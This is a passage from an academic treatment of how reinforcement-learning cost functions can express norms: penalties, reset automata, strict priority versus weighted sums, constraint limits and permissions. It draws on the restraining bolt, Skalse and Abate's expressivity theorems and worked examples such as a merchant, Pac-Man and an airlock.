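Neufeld and colleagues' solution, the normative restraining bolt, penalizes the agent when a violation condition becomes true and gives it no reward for compliance. They credit the idea to Anderson, who reduced obligation to a sanction.

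On the small map, a penalty p for taking wood lowers the value of disobedience by pγ⁴ and does not change the task values of the other two policies. Obedience is better than disobedience if p is above 103.14, the same lower limit as before. Obedience is also better than waiting, whatever the value of p, because obeying earns about 75 points and waiting loses about 10. There is no longer an upper limit, so a designer who is unsure how large the penalty should be can choose a high one.

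Penalties create a new problem with repeated violations. Once the merchant takes wood, it stays true that the merchant has taken wood at some point, so the automaton would remain in its final state. The merchant would keep incurring the penalty long after leaving the tree, and taking more wood would not increase the penalty.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty remains in force until the deadline. If a borrower gets a book wet on Monday and again on Thursday, an automaton that returned to its initial state on Monday would no longer record that the book is on loan, so the second soaking would go unpenalized.

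The type of obligation therefore affects how violations add up. A book that stays wet for three days incurs three daily penalties, but a book that is three days late incurs only one, because the automaton for returning it goes back to its initial state after the first violation and stays there until another loan. The borrower could then keep the book without further penalty. A library that wants it back needs another norm, such as a contrary-to-duty obligation to return a late book at once.

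In later work, Neufeld and colleagues build the reset into the combined states. They prove that a policy that is best for every norm at once minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. Such a policy may not exist if the norms conflict. The discount also gives the agent a reason to postpone a violation it cannot avoid. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps from now counts about a third as much as one today.

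### The merchant's norms

Neufeld and colleagues tested the penalties on a larger map, training the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each set of norms. Without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits.

The "pacifist" norms forbid entering dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5, and require a merchant under attack in one to give up its goods, with a penalty of 120 for failing to. The environment forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the first dangerous area. It entered, gave up its goods, and then avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through that area had more resources. According to Neufeld and colleagues, without the reset the merchant would have entered the second area too, because it would have incurred the penalty either way.

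Forcing the merchant to move made a difference. A merchant later trained with only the ban on dangerous areas, and not forced to move, circled near its home until time ran out. It was obeying the norm, although its behaviour looked like the waiting that rewards for compliance had caused. Every route to the market passes through a dangerous area, so a merchant that must never enter one cannot finish the task.

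The "early" norm is an achievement obligation. A merchant who has been at home must visit the market before sunset or incur a penalty of 50. The merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time. The map labels whether the sun is down, so the automaton only has to store the fact that the duty is in force, not count the hours.

These case studies show that an agent can learn a contrary-to-duty obligation and a deadline from penalties on automaton states, but they are small, and each reports one route on one map. Neufeld and colleagues also chose the penalties by trial and error. In the later paper, they computed the smallest penalties that would enforce the pacifist norms as 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the hand-picked values of 5 and 120. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) compares four versions of the restraining bolt, including one that computes its penalties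 from an order of priority. The newest version allows violations justified by the values behind the norms, because the people who write norms cannot foresee every circumstance.

### Always being able to return

An automaton can record what an agent has done, but some norms also concern what the agent could do next. Suppose a delivery robot must always be able to return to its charging station. It complies even if it never goes back, as long as it always could. It violates the norm if it enters a room with no way out, even if it has no reason to leave.

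A storeroom door might open from the inside in one building and lock behind the robot in another. If the robot enters and stays, its history of states and actions is the same in both buildings, but it has violated the norm only in the second. An automaton that takes this history as input will end in the same state either way. Skalse and Abate make the related point that linear temporal logic, the usual language for such formulas, can describe only what actually happens. Other temporal logics can also describe what is possible.

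The rule that the robot must always be able to reach the charging station is a modal instruction in Skalse and Abate's sense, like the library's ban on taking a book anywhere from which the borrower could not return it by the due date. In a building with a known transition function, a designer can assign a cost of 1 to each step in a state from which the robot cannot reach the station, and 0 to every other step. This cost ranks all policies correctly in that building.

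The storeroom example illustrates Skalse and Abate's theorem that no single ordinary reward can express such a rule in every environment. One robot stays at the charging station, and another enters the storeroom and stays there. In the first building, both comply, so a correct cost function must give them the same total cost. In the second building, it must give the robot in the storeroom a higher total. A fixed cost function gives each history the same total in both buildings, so it cannot meet both requirements. This argument applies to costs on complete outcomes as well as to Markov costs.

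In the optimum sense, a designer could crudely get around the problem by penalising entry to any storeroom in any building. The robot would then always comply, but it would also stay out of rooms that the norm allows it to enter.

Skalse and Abate argue that one correct reward for each known environment is not enough. The designer would have to list every state from which the robot could return, which takes a lot of work and detailed knowledge of the building. Much of the point of reinforcement learning is to train agents in environments that nobody has described in advance.

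They also explain why someone might prefer a norm about possibilities to a simpler one. An agent trained in a simulator could learn to avoid unsafe states, or to avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one. If the simulator underestimates some risks, the second norm leaves a margin for error.

An agent might also learn what is possible while it learns its task. Skalse and Abate sketch, but did not implement, a method in which the robot separately estimates how well it could do from each state if its only goal were to return. The designer then multiplies the reward for the main task by a number that is close to 1 when returning is easy and 0 when it is impossible.

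This product works only if the rewards for the main task are positive. If the robot receives a negative reward for every step, multiplying by 0 removes it in exactly the states from which the robot cannot return, so the robot would have a reason to enter them. Adding a separate penalty for those states would avoid this. In either case, the reward depends on the robot's current estimates as well as on its state and action, so it is not the single fixed reward that the theorem rules out.

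### Taking a cost function to a new environment

Norms that do not mention possibilities can also depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. They conclude that a designer may need to know exactly which environment the agent will be in.

We can describe their example as a building with two rooms. The agent starts in either room with equal probability, and must always press the red button in room 1 and the blue button in room 2. In one building, the red button keeps the agent where it is and the blue one moves it to the other room, so an obedient agent ends up in room 1. In another building, the effects are swapped, so an obedient agent ends up in room 2. If the cost depends only on which room the agent is in, room 1 must have the lower cost in the first building and room 2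 in the second.

The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If the cost can also depend on the action, the all-or-nothing cost described earlier, with 0 for the required button and 1 for the other, works in both buildings, and the designer can write it without a model of the environment. A norm that specifies which actions are forbidden in which states can therefore keep its cost function when the environment changes, at least in the optimum sense and as long as the agent has no other costs.

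Abel and colleagues suspected that their result also holds for rewards that depend on actions. A small variation on the example shows that it does for rankings of policies. Suppose the agent presses a button only once, and a ranking places a policy that gets only room 1 wrong level with one that gets only room 2 wrong. If the agent is equally likely to start in either room, the penalties for the two mistakes must be equal. If it is twice as likely to start in room 1 as in room 2, the penalty in room 2 must be twice as large, so no pair of penalties fits both cases.

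If the designer has a finite list of possible environments, Abel and colleagues' algorithms can search for one reward that works in all of them. They do not help with environments the designer did not think to list.

The penalty needed to enforce a norm also depends on the agent's main task. De Giacomo and colleagues write that the designer of a restraining bolt needs to know only the order of magnitude of the agent's other rewards, but the merchant's penalty depends on distances too. On the small map, the tree is six steps from the market, and the penalty for taking wood must exceed 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103. If the market were two steps away, the merchant would be paid for the wood sooner, and the penalty would have to exceed 50 + 100γ², or 131. A penalty of 110 would therefore enforce the ban on the original map but fail on the new one, even though the norm, its automaton and the price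 of wood are the same.

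## Conflicting duties and prohibitions that may not be traded

The merchant's penalty for taking wood had to outweigh the price of the wood. When two norms conflict, the penalty for violating one also has to outweigh the penalty for violating the other, so the designer must decide which norm should prevail. Sometimes the norms do not settle that question, and sometimes they require one to prevail however serious the violation of the other.

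### Two promises

Suppose a mediator has promised one side in a dispute to publish a report and promised the other side not to. The norm base contains both O(publish) and O(not publish), so the mediator will break one of them. This differs from the choice between visiting Ann on time and visiting Bob, where either visit was allowed.

Let a be the penalty for withholding the report, which breaks the promise to publish, and b the penalty for publishing it, which breaks the promise not to. If a is larger, only O(publish) is true, and if b is larger, only O(not publish) is true. If they are equal, neither is obligatory, and the mediator may do either. No cost function makes both duties true, because in any lowest-cost outcome the mediator either publishes or does not. This applies to costs on whole outcomes as well as to Markov costs.

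With equal penalties, the mediator's choice looks like one between tea and coffee, because both options have the same cost. Whether that cost is 5 or 0 does not affect this choice, but it can affect earlier ones. If a and b are both 5, a mediator who has made only one of the promises would, ignoring discounting, accept any cost below 5 to avoid making the other.

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus similarly argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that moral dilemmas give us a reason to arrange our lives so that they do not arise. She held that they do not show our principles to be inconsistent, since we could follow all of them in some circumstances. A cost function can express the reason to avoid dilemmas, provided the designer does not subtract the unavoidable penalty.

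Marcus also held that a dilemma leaves a residue, because the unfulfilled duty does not vanish. A mediator who publishes may owe the other side an explanation or compensation, whereas nobody owes an apology for choosing coffee. The penalty b gives the mediator no reason to apologise, because apologising does not reduce it. If the mediator is to make amends, the designer has to work out separately what would be owed, then add a contrary-to-duty obligation with its own penalty and a state that records which promise the mediator broke.

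### Strict priority and weighted sums

Many norm bases do include an order of priority. Suppose a delivery robot has a parcel that is due today. It can cross a courtyard full of flowerpots, take a longer road or wait until tomorrow:

| Option | Cost of lateness | Chance of breaking a flowerpot |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the courtyard | 0 | 0.2 |
| Take the road | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wait until tomorrow | 1 | 0 |

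If avoiding damage has strict priority over punctuality, we should rank policies lexicographically, first by damage and then by lateness. Taking the road then ranks first, waiting ranks second, and any policy that sometimes crosses the courtyard ranks below both.

As mentioned earlier, Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several rewards into one ranking only as a weighted sum. They require the combined reward to rank every policy correctly, with the states, actions, transition function, starting distribution and discount factor unchanged. Their argument has three main steps:

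1. For any policy, we can list the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes each action in each state. The policy's total under any Markov reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in this list.
2. If two policies have the same total under each of the original rewards, the ranking treats them as equal. The combined reward must therefore also give them equal totals.
3. By linear algebra, a sum that is always equal for two policies when the original sums are equal must itself be a weighted sum of the originals.

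Skalse and Abate compare this with the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about groups. If a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each member expects the same utility from both, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

For the robot, a weighted sum has the form "lateness plus w times damage". Suppose w is 1,000, and consider a policy that crosses the courtyard with probability 0.001 and otherwise takes the road. Its expected cost is

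0.999 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 0.2 × 1,000 ≈ 0.80.

This is lower than the cost of waiting, although the strict order ranks waiting higher because waiting never breaks a flowerpot. A larger w does not help, because the same reversal occurs at a smaller probability of crossing. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward reproduces a lexicographic order if at least two of the original rewards compete. Two rewards compete in this sense unless one gives every policy the same value, or they rank all policies in the same or exactly opposite order.

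A cost on whole outcomes also fails. As the probability of crossing approaches zero, the policy's expected cost approaches the cost of the road, which must be lower than the cost of waiting. When that probability is small enough, the policy therefore has a lower expected cost than waiting. The strict order violates continuity, one of the conditions for the reward hypothesis.

### Penalties that are large enough

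Strict priority is much easier to express in the optimum sense. Taking the road has a cost of 0.6 and crossing the courtyard has a cost of 0.2w, so the road is the only optimal choice for any w above 3.

The same approach works for any problem with finitely many states and actions, because such a problem has only finitely many deterministic, stationary policies. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference in expected violations between two of these policies, and let M be the most that the agent can save on its other costs by switching between them. If w is greater than M/δ, no saving can outweigh an avoidable increase in expected violations. This also holds when other policies, including randomised ones, are allowed, because their totals are averages of the totals of these policies. For the robot, M is 1 and δ is 0.2, so the formula gives 5, which is more than necessary.

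A designer can weight several ranked norms by powers of a single number b, with higher powers for higher priorities. Neufeld and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Sherali and Soyster that a solution respecting the ranking is also the best one under these weights if b is large enough.

These positive results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because they concern only the best policy, while the theorem concerns the whole ranking of policies. The difference can matter during training. With w = 4, the road is correctly the robot's best option. But crossing the courtyard has a cost of 0.8 and waiting has a cost of 1, so a robot that has not yet discovered the road will learn to cross the courtyard.

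Designers seldom know M and δ in advance. Neufeld and colleagues therefore developed an "ordered" version of the normative restraining bolt in 2025, which takes a ranking of the norms and computes the penalties. With a ranking, a lexicographically best policy exists even when the norms conflict. To find the penalties, they adapted a method that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had used to teach agents ethical behaviour:

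1. Compute all the policies that are optimal for some set of positive weights.
2. Select the one that fits the order of priority.
3. Use linear programming to find the smallest penalties under which this policy beats all the others by a small margin.

In a test of the method on the merchant, the duty to reach the market before sunset had priority over the ban on dangerous areas. According to Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), the merchant broke the ban once because it would otherwise have been stuck at the start of the map. It then obeyed the ban, even though breaking it again would have brought in more resources.

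The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the market deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline had the higher priority. This is probably because the merchant already earns rewards for selling goods at the market, whereas the penalty for entering a dangerous area has to outweigh the extra resources on that route. An observer who ranked the norms by penalty would get the order wrong. The cost function thus expresses the priority in the optimum sense but not in the verdict sense.

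The computation also takes a lot of time and memory, because the number of policies to compare can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Even on the merchant's small map, it took about two and a half hours and needed up to 256 GB of memory.

### A limit on violations

Some rules allow a limited amount of harm. Suppose the road is closed, so the robot can only cross the courtyard or wait. The owner of the flowerpots accepts a probability of damage of up to 0.1 per delivery. The robot should be late as rarely as possible without exceeding that limit.

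If the robot crosses with probability p, its chance of damage is 0.2p and its expected cost of lateness is 1 − p. The limit requires p to be at most 0.5, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin. Now suppose that, instead of a limit, the designer sets a penalty w for damage. The robot's expected cost is

(1 − p) + 0.2wp = 1 − (1 − 0.2w)p.

| Penalty for damage | Optimal behaviour | Chance of damage |
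|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Always cross | 0.2 |
| Exactly 5 | Any mixture | Anything from 0 to 0.2 |
| Above 5 | Always wait | 0 |

With a penalty below 5, the robot exceeds the limit. Above 5, it never delivers on time, although the owner would accept some risk. At exactly 5, tossing a coin is optimal, but so is every other policy, including always crossing, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to choose the coin. A different cost on whole outcomes would not help, because the expected cost would still be linear in p, and a linear function cannot have its only minimum between the endpoints.

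No penalty makes the right policy the only optimal one here. This is a stronger failure than the one for strict priority, where a large enough penalty did so and only the rest of the ranking was wrong. Skalse and Abate prove the corresponding result for rankings: no Markov reward expresses "satisfy the limit, then optimise" unless the limit makes no real difference. That happens if the two rewards already rank policies in the same way, if every policy satisfies the limit, or if no policy can do better than just reach it.

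*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post about Markov decision processes with limits, traces the failure to the fact that some deterministic policy is always optimal for a single reward. The same fact ruled out a reward for playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. With a limit, every deterministic policy may be worse than the best random one, so the post concludes that we cannot recast such problems as ordinary ones with the same states and actions. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, similarly show that rewards based only on the current state and action cannot in general capture a wider class of goals, which depend on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

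Random decisions may also be hard to justify to the people they harm, such as the owner of a broken flowerpot. The blog post notes that such decisions raise questions about accountability, and that engineers may therefore prefer deterministic policies. But it also shows that checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of limits is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

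### Remembering how much of the limit is left

If the robot makes a delivery every day, it can cross on alternate days instead of tossing a coin. Its damage then averages 0.1 per delivery over time. A Markov cost can enforce this schedule if the state records whether the robot crossed yesterday. With a cost of 1 for waiting, 0 for crossing after a day of waiting and 10 for crossing two days in a row, alternating is the only optimal policy. But this replaces the limit with a different rule, and the designer has to work out the schedule first.

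Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that does not require the designer to know the schedule. Their main example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. If the agent chooses each available move with equal probability, it meets the requirements exactly.

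The agent cannot learn to do this from a fixed set of weights. Suppose it earns 1 for each step at the base and a fixed amount for each step in each region. If both regions are worth less than 1, it returns to the base as often as possible and does not spend enough time in the regions. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other region, it goes there and stays. If everything is worth 1, all policies earn the same total.

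Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore include the weights in the state and train the agent to act well for every combination of weights. While the agent runs, a separate rule raises the weight of any region where it has spent too little time and lowers the weight where it has spent more than enough. The weights thus record how far behind the agent is on each requirement. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent meets all the requirements in the long run with probability one and comes close to the best possible reward. In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and did so in all 100 runs.

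In this method, the agent never minimises a single fixed total. The weights stay constant during training and change only when the agent is running. At each moment, the agent acts as if its current weights were permanent, and the rule that updates them enforces the limits.

Another approach is to record accumulated violations in the state and penalise any history that exceeds the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that, if the penalties are large enough, every optimal policy keeps to the limits on average. But the penalties can make an agent more cautious than the limits require. In a single delivery, one broken flowerpot exceeds the limit of 0.1, so a large penalty makes the robot wait every time, even though the owner was willing to accept some risk.

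### The car that never leaves the garage

Strict priority has strange consequences when no useful action is completely safe. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. If the garage is perfectly safe and the road is not, the car stays in the garage and ignores its passenger, however small the risk on the road.

A penalty and a limit lead to different choices. Suppose the car has three options:

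| Option | Chance of a collision | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 | 10 |
| Take the longer route | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Take the shorter route | 9 in a million | 0 |

Under a strict order, the car stays in the garage. With a penalty of 1 million for a collision, the expected total costs are 10, 2 and 9, so it takes the longer route. With a limit of 10 in a million on the collision risk, both routes are acceptable and it takes the shorter one. The penalty gives the car a reason to reduce the risk whenever doing so lowers the expected total cost, whereas the limit gives it no reason to be safer than required.

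A penalty of 10 million would keep the car in the garage, as strict priority requires. But if better brakes reduced the risk on the longer route to 1 in 10 million, its expected total would fall to 2 and the car would go. Under any finite penalty, the agent will accept a small enough chance of a collision in return for a given benefit. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but then every trip would have the same infinite expected total, whether the chance of a collision was one in a million or one in two. If staying in the garage also carried some risk, the car would have no basis for choosing between its options.

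Prohibitions on actions are easier to enforce than prohibitions on outcomes. Suppose an agent's other costs are always between 0 and M per step, and it can always avoid a forbidden action. If it never takes that action, its total cost is at most

M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1 − γ).

Any penalty above this amount makes taking the forbidden action worse than never taking it. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 101 is enough in every environment with the same bound and discount factor. A single penalty can therefore outweigh any benefit of driving through a red light, as long as the car can always stop in time. No single penalty can do the same for "never cause a collision", because the expected cost is the penalty multiplied by the probability of a collision, which can be arbitrarily small.

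A designer can also remove forbidden actions from the available ones, so that the agent never compares them with anything. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude describes "hard constraints" as bright lines around high-stakes behaviours in which Claude "should never engage". A passage of the constitution quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* places Claude's ethics "within the boundaries of the hard constraints", which describes the constraints as limits rather than weights.

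### Conflicting norms in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues used a looser order of priority in their Pac-Man study because of cases like the parked car. Pac-Man moves through a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. It earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. For a short time after eating either of two power pellets, it can eat the ghosts for 200 points each.

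The researchers trained agents under six norm bases, or sets of norms. Vegan contains only the ban on eating ghosts, and Hungry contains only the duty to eat one before the score reaches 100. HungryVegan contains both, so an agent whose score reaches 100 must break at least one of them. HungryPenaltyVegan, discussed earlier, adds the duty to stop after eating a ghost. The other two include a permission to eat blue ghosts.

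In HungryVegan, the duty to eat a ghost has priority over the ban on eating ghosts, so the best policy is to eat exactly one and to do so in time.

Computing the penalties as they had for the merchant was not feasible in an environment of this size, which is why the researchers searched for them. The measure they used to score each combination of penalties is the sum of

- the average game score, as a fraction of the highest possible score, and
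- for each norm, the average fraction of possible violations that the agents avoided, multiplied by a power of b that depends on the norm's priority.

With b = 10, the value used in the search, a norm of rank 2 has a weight of 100 and a norm of rank 1 has a weight of 10. A rise of one percentage point in violations of the higher norm is then acceptable if violations of the lower norm fall by more than ten points. Increasing b brings the measure closer to strict priority, while a b close to 1 gives nearly equal weight to the norms and the game score.

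Neufeld and colleagues tested the effect of b on the norm base that combines Hungry, the ban and the permission. Larger values of b led to slightly better compliance with the duty to eat a ghost and much worse compliance with the ban. This supports their case against strict priority. Their measure is a weighted sum, the only way of combining objectives that Skalse and Abate's theorem allows, apart from differences in discounting. They avoided the theorem's restrictions by giving up strict priority.

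In the search, a higher penalty for Vegan reduced both violations and the game score, until both levelled off. For HungryVegan, too high a penalty for eating ghosts could make agents neglect the duty to eat one.

The table shows the results for the two norm bases that combine the ban and the duty. The researchers chose the penalties for each base using PPO, then trained DQN agents with the same penalties.

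| Average per game | HungryVegan, PPO | HungryVegan, DQN | HungryPenaltyVegan, PPO | HungryPenaltyVegan, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to eat a ghost in time | 0.036 | 0.406 | 0.033 | 0.119 |
| Violations of the ban on eating ghosts | 1.03 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| Games won | 82% | 18% | 90% | 77% |
| Game score | 909 | 44 | 1,030 | 856 |

For comparison, PPO agents trained without norms failed to eat a ghost in time in 73% of games, and DQN agents in 65%.

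Under HungryVegan, the PPO agents came close to the best policy. They usually ate one ghost in time, and ate more than one in only 5.6% of games.

The DQN agents behaved very differently with the same penalties. They failed to eat a ghost in time in about 41% of games and ate one in at most 9%. In about half of their games they broke neither norm, which is possible only if the score never reached 100, the deadline for eating a ghost. They also won very few games. Neufeld and colleagues regard this norm base as difficult for DQN, so the agents probably failed to learn rather than found a way around the conflict. Agents that learned from images of the game also did badly when the norms conflicted. The researchers explain that the penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, while the penalty for not eating one comes late and is therefore hard to connect with its cause.

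DQN did much better under HungryPenaltyVegan, although that norm base contains an extra duty to stop. The researchers searched for its penalties separately, so the improvement may come from the new penalties and not from the extra duty.

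## Permission as the absence of prohibition

No norm in the Pac-Man study covers whether Pac-Man turns left or right at a junction, so both turns are weakly permitted. A cost function has no separate entry for such permissions, so a designer has to infer them from the costs. The designer could count an option as permitted if it ties for the lowest cost, or if its cost is below some threshold.

### Two doors of an airlock

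Treating all options tied for best as permitted follows standard deontic logic, in which A is permitted when it holds in at least one ideal world. Abel and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that act over time. Their "set of acceptable policies" can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies. A Markov reward expresses the set if every policy in it is optimal and every other policy is worse.

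Suppose a robot reaches the inner door of an airlock and then the outer door, and can open each or leave it shut. The state records which door the robot has reached, but not whether it opened the other one. Let k be the total cost of leaving both doors shut. Opening the inner door adds i to this total, and opening the outer door adds o after discounting. Both i and o can be negative.

| Doors opened | Total cost |
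|---|---|
| Neither | k |
| Inner only | k + i |
| Outer only | k + o |
| Both | k + i + o |

The safety rule forbids opening both doors and allows the other three policies. If those three have equal cost, i and o must both be zero, so opening both doors also has cost k. Any Markov cost function that permits the three safe policies by giving them equal cost therefore permits the dangerous one too. Abel and colleagues prove this for an abstract environment with two states and two actions.

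Even a threshold on total cost cannot express the rule that the robot must open exactly one of the two doors. Suppose the total is k when both doors stay closed, and opening the doors adds i and o respectively. The acceptable totals, k + i and k + o, add up to 2k + i + o, and so do the unacceptable totals, k and k + i + o. If both acceptable totals were below a threshold and both unacceptable totals were above it, the acceptable totals would have the smaller sum.

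That proof assumes that the costs of the two doors add up. Another argument from Abel and colleagues also works when opening one door changes what happens later. Starting from any policy, an agent can reach a given optimal policy by changing its action in one state at a time, without raising its total cost at any step. If a cost threshold separated acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, a path that starts at an acceptable policy would stay within the acceptable set. But a robot that switches from opening only the inner door to opening only the outer door, one change at a time, must at some point open both or neither.

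As with "always move in the same direction", recording more information in the state solves the problem. If the state also records whether the inner door is open, a designer can assign a cost of 1 to opening the outer door while the inner door is open. To require exactly one open door, the designer can also assign a cost of 1 to leaving the outer door shut while the inner door is shut. Every acceptable history then has a cost of 0.

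Some sets of policies cannot be expressed by a cost function because the policies differ only in situations the robot never reaches. If it never reaches the outer door, for example, no cost function can distinguish a policy of opening the door from one of leaving it shut. Abel and colleagues count this as a counterexample, whereas Bowling and colleagues treat the two policies as equally good because they lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Treating them as equally good seems right for most rules about conduct, but not for a rule about what an agent should be prepared to do.

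Several costs together can express sets of policies that a single cost cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, some reward with several dimensions characterises it. At the airlock, two costs are enough. One counts the doors the robot opens, and the other counts the doors it leaves shut. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 1 on each cost allows only the two policies that open exactly one door. But a single Markov reward suits dynamic programming and so works with a wide variety of existing algorithms, as *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out.

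### Testing a set of policies

For larger environments, Abel and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints. Their test has four steps:

1. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, calculate how often the agent can expect to visit each state, discounting later visits.
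3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same total reward, and every fringe policy to have a total that is lower by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the set. If not, no Markov reward does.

The test can omit the other unacceptable policies because any step-by-step improvement from one of them to an optimal policy must pass through the fringe. For the rule against opening both doors, the fringe contains only the policy of opening both, and ε must be zero because the other three policies are required to tie.

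The test is efficient as long as rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a similar problem, finding a reward that fits a list of comparisons between policies, is NP-hard when every reward must be 0 or 1. A cost restricted to "violation" and "no violation" is therefore no easier to find.

Their experiment with random sets of policies, described earlier, used this test. For each set, they checked whether some reward could make all the acceptable policies tie, or at least make them all better than the unacceptable ones. They varied six features of the environment or the set, including the number of states, the number of actions and the discount factor. Each set contained two policies, except when they varied the set's size.

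Many sets passed only the looser check. Fewer sets passed when they had more acceptable policies or when those policies were less alike. The airlock example suggests why. Two acceptable policies that differ in one state can both be optimal without making a third policy optimal. If they differ in two states that the agent visits, the policies that combine one's action in the first state with the other's action in the second also become optimal.

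These results show that the airlock is not an isolated case, but they do not establish how many real norms cause the same problem. Many rules just list the forbidden actions in each state, and such rules pass the test as long as the agent can reach those states. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

Another experiment used the test to design a reward for the small grid with a goal and a fire. The agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves, and the two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A standard learning algorithm trained on this reward quickly found one of the two. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

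### Everything below a threshold

A threshold on total cost can express the rule against opening both doors. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each door it opens. Ignoring discounting, the four policies have total costs of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the three safe policies from the dangerous one. The cost function therefore succeeds in the ranking sense. But a robot that minimises this cost always leaves both doors shut, so its permission to open one has no effect on what it does.

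Adding the robot's other aims to the cost function does not help. If each door the robot goes through lowers the total cost by 3, the totals become 0, −2, −2 and −4, and the robot opens both doors. If opening a door instead adds a cost of 4, it opens neither. A designer could set the cost at 2 for the inner door and 4 for the outer one, but the robot would then open only the inner door and never use its permission to open the outer door instead.

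An agent could use the whole permission if it accepted any policy whose cost is below the threshold and chose among them in some other way. It would then no longer be minimising its cost, and the designer would have to store the threshold separately, because it cannot be worked out from the four totals.

### Better than duty requires

The same difficulty arises with supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond what duty requires. Suppose giving blood is better than staying at home, both are permitted, and missing a booked appointment is wrong. A designer might assign these options costs of 0, 1 and 5.

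If only the lowest-cost option is permitted, giving blood becomes a duty. If the designer lowers the cost of staying at home to 0, both options are permitted, but giving blood is no longer better. A threshold between 1 and 5 gives the right answer, but a stricter morality that required everyone to give blood could use the same three costs with a threshold below 1. A ranking can therefore make the better act optional only if something other than the ranking separates permitted acts from forbidden ones.

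Some philosophers reject the line between permitted and prohibited acts. Alastair Norcross defends a scalar form of utilitarianism, on which acts are better or worse but there is no further fact about which of them are required. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross responds to several critics, one of whom worries that this approach does not properly accommodate blame. A cost function without a threshold fits the scalar view well, but an inspector cannot use it to determine who has done something wrong.

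Others use a second ranking to separate permitted acts from prohibited ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case in which someone in moderate pain has two painkillers and needs both because they have built up a tolerance. Two strangers in the same amount of pain need only one tablet each. Giving the tablets away would relieve twice as much pain, but keeping them seems permissible.

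The philosopher Douglas Portmore accommodates this with a theory called Schefflerian utilitarianism. One ranking counts only the benefit to other people, and the other counts everyone's benefit but multiplies the agent's own by ten. An act is permitted unless some alternative is better on both rankings. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, the figures are:

| Option | Benefit to others | Total, with the owner's benefit multiplied by ten |
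|---|---|---|
| Takes both tablets | 0 | 10 |
| Gives one to each stranger | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves both in a drawer | 0 | 0 |

Taking the tablets and giving them away are both permitted, because each is better than the other on one ranking. Leaving them in a drawer is forbidden, because giving them away is better on both. An earlier theory by Ted Sider ranks options by the benefit to others and by the unweighted total benefit. It allows people to make sacrifices that do more harm than good overall, but in this case it requires the owner to give the tablets away.

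The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the multiplier of ten seems arbitrary, and that the second ranking seems ad hoc because its only purpose is to avoid unwelcome results. With that multiplier, for example, the owner could keep the two tablets if they could help nine strangers but would have to give them away if they could help eleven. Portmore has since developed more sophisticated versions that try to address these problems.

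### When the available options change

Two rankings can also produce permissions that no single ranking could. The economist Amartya Sen formulated two conditions on choices from different menus, or lists of available options. In terms of permission, they are:

- **Contraction:** If an option is permitted, it remains permitted when other options disappear.
- **Expansion:** If two options are both permitted, adding more options leaves either both of them permitted or neither.

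Lowest-cost choices satisfy both conditions. An option with the lowest cost on a menu still has the lowest cost when other options are removed, and two options that tie still tie when more are added.

*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) uses a condition called Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, then y is wrong in every situation where x is available. Brown proves that a moral theory amounts to maximising a single complete ranking of outcomes if and only if it satisfies Dominance, always permits at least one option, and gives all agents with the same options the same permissions. For a single agent and finitely many outcomes, a cost function can represent any such ranking. The earlier choice between visiting Ann and visiting Bob violates Dominance, because visiting Ann late is wrong when visiting her on time is possible but permitted when it is not.

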